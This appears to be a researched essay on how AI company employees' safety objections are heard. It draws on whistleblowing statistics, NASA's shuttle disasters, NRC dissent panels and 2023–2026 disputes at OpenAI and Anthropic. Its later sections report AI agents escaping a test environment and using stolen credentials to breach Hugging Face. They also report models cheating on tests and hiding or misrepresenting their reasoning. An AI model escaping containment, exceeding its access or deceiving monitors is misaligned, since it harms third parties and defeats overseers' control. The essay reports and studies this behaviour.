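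Curşeu and colleagues mention research that bears on Neel Nanda's advice to become a trusted adviser. According to an old theory in social psychology, people earn credit with a group by going along with it and use up that credit when they dissent. An experiment testing the theory found that dissenters had the most influence if they had agreed with the group at first. This supports Nanda's advice but leaves open how long an employee should wait before dissenting. Curşeu and colleagues also mention a finding that groups sometimes thought in more complex ways after the dissenter had left, apparently because they no longer felt threatened. A company might therefore take an evaluator's warning more seriously once she has resigned.

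Trust seems to work in a similar way. De Dreu and Weingart cite research showing that task conflict is less likely to come with personal conflict in teams whose members trust each other. They conclude that disagreement can help only where trust and openness are fairly high, and even then only if somebody manages it well.

Competence matters as well, because dissenters who were right helped far more than dissenters who were wrong (62% against 26% in the pilot experiment). Looking competent may matter too. In two experiments from the 1990s, the dissenter had all the information and the group did better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect the others may have listened partly because they took the dissenter for an expert. An evaluator who brings the test plan and the logs has an advantage over a colleague who only has a bad feeling about the launch, even if that feeling is correct.

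Finally, an objection has to reach somebody who can act on it. In *Voice Flows to and Around Leaders* (2013), James Detert and colleagues studied 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when people, including those from other units, took their ideas and concerns to the unit's leader. They did worse when people mostly spoke to co-workers with little power to change anything. The causation could run backwards here too, because people in a failing unit may give up on the boss and complain to each other instead. But it is hard to see how a concern could improve a decision without reaching anyone involved in it.

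The evaluator has to talk to her nine colleagues to find out what they know, but if it ends there, she has probably only worried them. The conversations are worth having if somebody then takes the combined evidence to the people deciding on the launch, or to an overseer who can get their attention.

### What a study inside an AI company would measure

Credit union staff and students choosing pilots are in a very different situation from people making a launch decision at a frontier AI company. A company could study its own decisions directly, but simply comparing launches with and without a new procedure for hearing objections would require too many launches. Suppose that leaders overlook a serious problem in 10% of launches, and that the new procedure would cut this to 5%. To detect the improvement reliably, a researcher would need roughly 435 launches with the procedure and 435 without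 it.

Mock launches would be more practical. The company could prepare realistic test files, plant a known flaw in half of them and divide the clues among the reviewers, as in a hidden profile. It could then randomly assign groups to different procedures, such as writing down private estimates before the meeting, hearing the boss's opinion first or last, or having a devil's advocate. Because the researchers would know which files were flawed, they could count both the flaws each procedure caught and the sound launches it needlessly delayed. About 60 groups per procedure would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 7% and 26% in the pilot experiment, and a company with thousands of employees could form that many groups.

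A mock launch leaves out the money, the deadline and the boss who might hold a grudge, so the company would also need records of real launches. Before each decision, everyone involved would privately write down how likely they thought a serious problem was and what they knew that others might not. Researchers could then see who had a concern but kept quiet, which no study of complaints alone can show. They would also record whether each concern reached the person deciding, whether it was about facts, acceptable risk or rules, and whether it changed anything. A year later, they would check whether the people who objected were still invited to meetings.

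The hardest thing to learn is whether an objection was right. If the company delays a launch and fixes the model, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, and if it launches and nothing goes wrong, that may have been luck. When the dispute is about facts, the company can partly solve this by finishing the disputed test whatever leadership decides. The evaluator's company could run the missing 200 attempts after the launch, on the released version of the model. If none succeeded, her worry about that test would have been wrong, or at least less justified than she thought. If several did, the company would have learned something about its model and about how it treats evaluators.

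## How often are employees' warnings right?

Companies receive millions of reports from employees every year, and of those they investigate to a conclusion, they find a little under half at least partly true. Most reports concern past or existing problems, such as a theft, a bullying manager or a blocked fire exit. Warnings about the future, such as that a spacecraft will break up or that an AI model will help somebody attack a power grid, are much harder to check, and nobody has good figures on how often they are right.

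### What investigators find

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for thousands of organisations, including Anthropic. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. It measures accuracy by the substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that investigators find to be at least partly true. At the median organisation this was 44%, down from 46% the year before. The rate depends heavily on the subject, as these figures for all organisations together show:

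| Subject of the report | Substantiated |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse or theft of company assets | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Workplace health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Employees are right more often about things an investigator can check directly than about somebody's motives, or at least investigators confirm more of those reports. The hypothetical evaluator could make either kind of report. Her claim that the team ran 100 attempts instead of 300 is as easy to check as a report of a missing laptop, but her belief that the manager wanted to protect the launch date is harder to confirm, like an accusation of discrimination.

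NAVEX's 44% slightly overstates the share of all reports that are confirmed, because it leaves out those that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and can't resolve the other 20. Its substantiation rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%, although it confirmed only 35% of the reports it received.

Companies also investigate themselves, which could lower the rate. A company that confirms a report of retaliation is admitting that it punished an employee for speaking up, and it may have to defend that in court. Some of the people who report retaliation are surely mistaken, since somebody who complained in March and got a poor review in June can't easily tell whether one led to the other. The 16% is therefore weak evidence of how many of these employees were right. Even among the middle 80% of organisations, substantiation rates range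 from 8% to 83%, and it's hard to believe that employees' honesty varies that much.

At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. People may be more willing to sign a report when they are sure of it. Investigators also find it harder to question someone they can't identify, and only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Still, a warning can be wrong more often than not and be a very good reason to investigate. If 5% of comparable situations involved wrongdoing (an invented figure), a report that raised the chance to 34% would have multiplied the odds by about 10, and one that raised it to 50% would have multiplied them by 19.

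### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied what happens to companies that receive many internal whistleblower reports. They used NAVEX's records of nearly two million reports at about 1,000 public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019). They summarised the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) before a journal published it in 2020.

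Companies that used their hotlines more had less legal trouble afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one with more hotline use than five in six companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies with more hotline use also paid fewer government fines, and the study found no evidence that their employees complained to regulators more often.

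If the number of reports only reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch infer that reports give managers a chance to fix problems early. This is plausible, but the companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used their hotlines less. A well-run company might encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so it could have many reports and few lawsuits even if nobody read the reports.

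The study doesn't measure whether any particular report was true. It is better evidence against the common assumption that a rise in complaints is a sign that a company is getting worse. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that AI safety staff worry about most, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims who could sue.

### The whistleblowers people remember

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what encourages whistleblowers to come forward, what deters them and how the process usually unfolds. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, with the higher figure including cases where the record was unclear. Careers suffered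 in 43–57% of cases, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats.

The share of whistleblowers who reported to someone outside the organisation also rose, from half for their first report to at least 83% for their last.

These 30 cases can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports succeeded, which leaves out anyone who raised a false alarm or was ignored. The retaliation figure could be biased in either direction. Journalists like stories about persecuted heroes, which would make retaliation look too common, but the list would also omit employees who gave up after the first threat, which would make it look too rare. AIWI's collection of 22 cases from AI and other technology companies, chosen from more than 70, has a similar problem. All six of the named whistleblowers brought about some change at their company, but people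 who achieved nothing are less likely to become known.

Surveys of ordinary employees avoid some of this. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that 44% of people in the United States who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. The compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger reports that a worldwide survey by the same organisation put the figure at 46% in 2023. These figures may be too high, because respondents judged for themselves what counted as retaliation, though the companies' own 16% may be too low. Even so, employees who expect no consequences are probably being naive.

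### Does reporting internally get people punished?

A more alarming figure has reached AI company staff through AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), which states that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. It adds that the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, therefore urges great caution about using a company's own channels.

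The figure probably comes from court decisions rather than the SEC. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* (Kohn, Petit and colleagues) covers 102 retaliation cases brought under two US laws between 2010 and 2018. In 91% of them the employee had reported only internally, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. Nineteen of the cases had a ruling that illegal retaliation took place, and in 18 of those (95%) the employee had reported only internally.

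Almost all employees who report a problem first report it inside the company. In a 2011 survey of US employees, only 3% of first reports went to an outsider, according to the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), and Australian public servants gave nearly the same answer. Kohn and colleagues conclude that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation, but they don't give the total number of people who reported internally, which is needed to calculate a rate. Internal reporters could make up most retaliation cases simply because there are more of them.

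Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct, 970 of them internally at first, and every one of them has the same 20% chance of suffering retaliation.

- Of the 970 who started inside, 194 suffer retaliation.
- Of the 30 who started outside, 6 do.
- So 97% of the retaliation cases involve people who first reported internally, although the choice made no difference to anyone's risk.

The 95% is therefore about what we would expect if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. The same numbers are also only weak evidence that going outside is riskier. Only 2% of reporters in the survey went outside and never told their employer, compared with 5% of those in the court cases, but that 5% is about five people. The survey also covered every kind of misconduct, while the court cases came under securities laws.

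Court cases are also an unusual sample, because they include only employees who sued, and few of them win. The legal scholar Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, one of the two laws, and found that only 3.6% of complainants won at the first stage. Employees who report anonymously to a regulator may also escape punishment because their employer never finds out, which supports anonymity as much as it supports reporting outside the company. Kohn and the other contributors to his study work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, which may have made the stronger conclusion attractive to them, though it doesn't make them wrong.

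The comparison also treats internal and external reporting as alternatives, when external reporting usually follows internal reporting. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) studied 868 people who had called a British advice line. Callers typically raised a concern two or three times inside the organisation before trying anyone outside, if they ever did, and tended to look for someone more independent each time. Retaliation can lead employees to report outside. In a 2013 survey cited in *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014), 40% of US employees who did so gave retaliation after their first internal report as a reason.

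Without a comparison between people with similar concerns who took different routes, the evaluator can't conclude from the 95% that she should skip the internal memo. The surveys do support keeping dated copies of what she sent, where company rules allow it, and talking to a lawyer early.

### Challenger and Columbia

Hotline figures are of limited help with warnings about things that haven't happened yet. The most famous of these warnings came from engineers who worked on NASA's space shuttle.

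On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, but the forecast was for a freezing night. After NASA managers criticized the recommendation, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

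The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, reported in June 1986 that a joint in the right-hand booster had failed. NASA's top launch officials had never heard about the engineers' objection, and the commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had.

It also found that the engineers had a stronger case than the one they presented. The evidence looked inconclusive because everyone was looking only at flights with O-ring damage, and the damage was serious on a flight at 75°F as well as on the coldest flight. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Thiokol and NASA had these numbers before the launch.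 The engineers were right, but a manager who judged them only on their presentation could have concluded that they were wrong.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests. None produced a picture, partly because managers thought foam was a maintenance problem and partly because the requests went through the wrong channels. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to management. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

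The board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. NASA was supposed to make its managers prove that the shuttle was safe, but they had instead made the engineers prove that it was unsafe, which the engineers couldn't do without photographs. The engineers had warned that nobody knew how bad the damage was and that finding out would take little effort. Most of them did not predict a disaster, and their analysis, which had large gaps, found no threat to the flight.

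### Warnings that came to nothing

People study these two warnings because the shuttles were lost. No inquiry went through the other 133 shuttle flights to count the objections that proved groundless, so the two cases don't by themselves show that managers should listen to worried engineers.

One such objection is on record from the morning of the Challenger launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe launch because ice on the launch pad might break loose and hit the vehicle. NASA launched anyway, and ice had nothing to do with the accident. The O-rings failed instead, as another contractor had warned they might in the cold. The Rogers Commission described Rockwell's concern in detail because it was investigating a disaster, and both warnings would probably be forgotten if the O-rings had held.

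Foam has a similar history. The Columbia board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. An engineer who had predicted disaster every time would have been wrong dozens of times before being right. Managers had seen many alarming things turn out fine, and they wrongly concluded from these safe returns that foam was harmless. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan pointed out that Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights, and that the line between tolerable and intolerable damage was much less clear to them than it is in hindsight.

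### How NASA handles dissent now

After Columbia, the investigators told NASA to take control of technical requirements away from the managers responsible for schedules and budgets. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, senior specialists who neither report to the projects they oversee nor get funding from them. Project managers can't make an exception to a technical requirement unless the authority responsible for it agrees. When a decision puts people at risk, the technical authorities must agree on the technical merits, the manager must formally accept the risk, and the people who will bear it, such as the astronauts, must consent.

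Anyone who still disagrees can use a process that NASA calls formal dissent. Its rules give team members three choices when a decision goes against them: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and dissent formally. The middle choice is "disagree and commit", but here employees choose it for themselves. A formal dissent goes roughly like this:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record. It should rest on a sound rationale and matter enough for senior managers to review it.
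2. Both sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and what each recommends. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.
3. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also receives notice.
4. Management decides, and the written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal upward, as far as the head of NASA.

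The joint document is the best part of this because the evaluator and her manager would have to agree in writing on how many attempts the team had planned and how many it ran. Leadership would then learn about the 200 missing attempts regardless of which of the two it believed.

The new arrangements got a public test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned another part of the tank that could shed foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

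The shuttle's safe landing is weak evidence that the two objectors were wrong. If they thought there was a 5% chance of losing the shuttle and Griffin thought it was 1%, a safe return was 95% likely on their view and 99% likely on his, so it should shift the odds between the two views by only about 4%. The dispute was also largely about acceptable risk. Griffin was willing to risk a vehicle to keep the station's construction on schedule, and a safe landing can't show whether that was the right trade.

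NASA's rule about consent doesn't transfer easily to AI. Seven astronauts can accept the risk of a flight for themselves, but a model might help someone attack a hospital or power company, and nobody can accept that risk on behalf of everyone who relies on it.

### The nuclear regulator's panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, goes further than NASA by having colleagues review the disagreement. Under one official procedure, staff can refuse to endorse a document the agency is still working on and attach their reasons, which counts as advice in this report. Under another, they can push back after the agency has taken a position by filing a differing professional opinion.

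A differing professional opinion goes through these steps:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee files a form describing the agency's view, the opposing view and what might happen if the agency doesn't change course.
3. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies and passes it to the director of the office concerned.
4. The director appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the seats.
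5. The panel and the employee agree on a written statement of the concerns, so that the panel can't answer an easier question. It then studies the evidence and reports to the director.
6. The director makes a written decision. The NRC aims to finish within 120 days.
7. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

The NRC publishes a summary afterwards and can release the case file if the employee wants. The weak point of the process is that the panel only advises. A director makes the decision, at least until an appeal, and that director's own office may have taken the disputed position.

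Employees file only a handful of these opinions a year, too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, and the outcomes don't divide neatly into right and wrong. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, objected to the agency's rules on cracked steam generator tubes, which could release radioactive material if they failed. Most of the decade passed before the NRC asked its independent committee of technical advisers to settle the dispute. In 2001 the committee found that plants could keep operating under the existing rules, but that several of Hopenfeld's points had merit and needed more research.

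Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that crucial equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. A panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The panel's judgement is some evidence that he was mistaken, but the panel was part of the NRC itself, and the plant could run for decades without an earthquake strong enough to show who was right.

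Still, the NRC's files include objections that failed, which lists of famous whistleblowers lack. An AI company that kept similar files could at least find out how often independent reviewers agreed with its staff. That rate would measure expert agreement rather than truth, but it would be far better than relying on the cases people happen to remember.

### The missing false-alarm rate

The shuttle shows how little two vindicated warnings reveal. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two, and engineers raised concerns about both. How often such concerns were right depends entirely on how many of the other 133 flights also prompted a serious objection:

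| Share of safe flights with a serious objection | False alarms | Chance that an objection was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 | 60% |
| 10% | about 13 | 13% |
| 50% | about 67 | 3% |

These shares are invented, because nobody knows the real one. The history of Challenger and Columbia fits all three rows equally well.

Even the bottom row might justify acting, depending on what the objector wants. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, delaying makes sense whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. Columbia's engineers only wanted photographs, which would have been worth taking even if the chance of disaster were much lower. Asking for the missing 200 attempts is similarly modest, but cancelling a model would need much stronger grounds.

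Waiting for a track record won't solve the problem quickly. In the earlier disagreement between a 5% and a 1% chance of disaster, if both estimates started out equally credible, it would take about 73 safe launches in a row, all at the same level of risk, to make the lower estimate 20 times as likely as the higher one. For a dispute between 1% and 0.1%, it would take more than 330. AI models change so much from one launch to the next that a company will never have 73 comparable launches.

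An evaluator's best warnings may look like false alarms, because a company that acts on them never sees the harm they prevented. Finishing a disputed test only partly settles whether a warning was right. It can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether anybody would have used it to cause a catastrophe. No hotline, court record or dissent programme has produced a false-alarm rate for dangers that are both rare and severe, so an executive who says that safety staff are always worrying about nothing is guessing, as is an employee who says that their warnings usually turn out to be right.

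## What happened when AI company staff objected

The public record shows how leaders have treated safety staff, though nobody knows how often those staff are right. Since 2023, AI company employees have objected to decisions in memos, mass letters, resignations and newspaper interviews. Most of the publicly known cases happened at OpenAI. It is usually hard to tell whether an objection changed anything or whether leaders had other reasons to act.

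### The staff who brought back their chief executive

The largest staff revolt so far supported a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

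The dismissal had begun with a warning from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent members, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors acted on the warning, but nearly all the other employees, most of whom had presumably not seen the memo, then pressed them to reverse the dismissal, as did Microsoft and other investors. Sutskever also signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

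Later events did not settle whether the board was right. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. But OpenAI released only a summary of its findings, and the firm reported to directors who had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

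The number of employees who signed the letter is weak evidence in Sam Altman's favour. OpenAI's board had told staff almost nothing, some felt pressure to sign, and the dismissal threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The episode shows that staff can help overturn a decision when nearly all of them join in, investors agree and another employer will hire them at once, but an evaluator who wants to finish a test has none of these advantages.

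### Departures and exit agreements

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and spread its work across other research groups.

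OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. It dissolved a team that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. It later disbanded the mission alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's goal of benefiting humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's seven employees moved elsewhere in the company, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The disputed break-up of the catastrophic-risk team in 2026 would be the fourth such reorganisation.

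There is a reasonable case for these changes. As The Next Web pointed out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Moving biology and cybersecurity specialists into the teams that build the models lets them analyze risks alongside the engineers. Whether this makes the company safer depends on whether a specialist in a product team can insist on finishing a test when everyone else on the team wants to ship, which outsiders can't see.

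Staff complaints had a clearer effect on OpenAI's exit agreements. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how the company had been pressing departing employees to sign broad promises not to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal did not change the policy, but within days of Vox publishing the story in May, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take back shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed the company to do so.

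This is one of the few cases in which leaders clearly gave way on a staff complaint, but the concession was easy to win because anyone could see what was wrong with the policy without knowing anything about AI, and dropping it delayed no launch. The reversal also depended on OpenAI keeping its promise. Bullock and Arnold noted that it did not change the law, so OpenAI or any other AI company could propose similar terms again. The "Right to Warn" letter followed a few weeks later.

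### The emails before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that they were worried nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times first reported this on 29 September, and the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of its story in *OpenAI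 was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

This is the strongest public case for pushing back. Reporters saw the emails, so the employees can't have improved their warning in hindsight, and the kind of failure they feared then happened. Better monitoring is also a modest request, much closer to the photographs that Columbia's engineers wanted than to a cancelled launch.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring would have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on a replay of the breach, and the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI built the system after the breach, when its engineers already knew what the attack looked like, so the replay probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time.

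Besides the emails, OpenAI failed to act on technical signs, over the weeks before the breach, that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. This makes it less likely that the executives were simply hostile to two troublesome employees. They seem to have been in too much of a hurry to notice warnings of any kind, which is only slightly better.

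It is also unclear how far up the emails went. OpenAI staff told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. (*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises this part of the report.) An employee's warning to "leadership" may therefore not have reached the person who would have acted on it. As with the shuttle, nobody has counted the worried emails that OpenAI executives received that year about things that turned out fine.

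### Calls for a slowdown

By then, far more staff had asked for a way for the whole industry to slow down. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it on the first day.

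But the statement's website lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories, and the statement made no demand of any employer, so this was not a case of staff standing up to their bosses. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained why they might not, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

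On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating AI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw his posts.

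In an unusual response, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A senior employee could evidently say this without leaving, which is a point in Anthropic's favour, though the lack of a plan is less reassuring. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the resignation also helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. Resigning achieved more than most memos do, but it meant Coxon could no longer influence the next training run.

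The same month, Amodei argued in an essay that frontier AI had become too dangerous to develop at its present speed, and he called on the whole industry to slow down. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also said Anthropic would let outside evaluators check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He had signed the staff statement himself, so he hardly needed his employees to persuade him to take these positions.

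### The rift over carrying it out

A chief executive who calls for everyone to slow down commits to very little until rivals or governments agree. President Trump resisted the idea and stressed America's lead in AI. At the end of September, the big AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pledge after talks with Trump, who called it "morally binding", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Staff who had welcomed their leaders' words began to ask what the companies would do in the meantime.

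David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October about why he was leaving. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that an industry whose safety controls fail repeatedly is not fit to build minds that could surpass human intelligence. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that he wanted safety standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

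That answer fits poorly with the summer's events, since OpenAI was not safely managing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the pause is a real response, roughly what a nuclear regulator would demand after an accident. The two sides disagree about whether it shows that the company's culture works or that the company needed an accident before it would act.

On 24 November Axios reported a deeper disagreement. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They gave two main reasons. The first was that training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat on them. The second was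 that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that leaders would put profits first.

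OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed pre-training one recent model to improve security. The spokesperson was right about internal use, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face breach. Releasing models more slowly would therefore address only part of the employees' worry.

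The article can't show how common the fear is, because its two dozen sources are few compared with the thousands of employees at the two companies, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. Outsiders can't test whether the fear is justified, since they have no access to the models. An experiment could in principle show whether a model can be controlled, but whether to keep training in the meantime depends on how much risk is acceptable.

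### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR's people, including a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, had spent six days in OpenAI's offices.

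OpenAI said in a public statement that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied that OpenAI had dismissed them for speaking out.

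The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They denied leaking to the press and denied dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not call for. Each also described the dismissal separately:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
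- Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had granted her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

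Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October. Their letter to Altman repeated reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, as Constantin reported. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

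Disappearing messages are weak evidence that someone is leaking secrets, because people who are merely afraid of their employer use them too. Sutskever sent his 2023 memo to the directors in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

The timing is also ambiguous. In September all three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. He lost his job about three weeks later. But many OpenAI employees have criticised the company or signed letters about AI risk and kept their jobs, and Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the posts to the dismissals.

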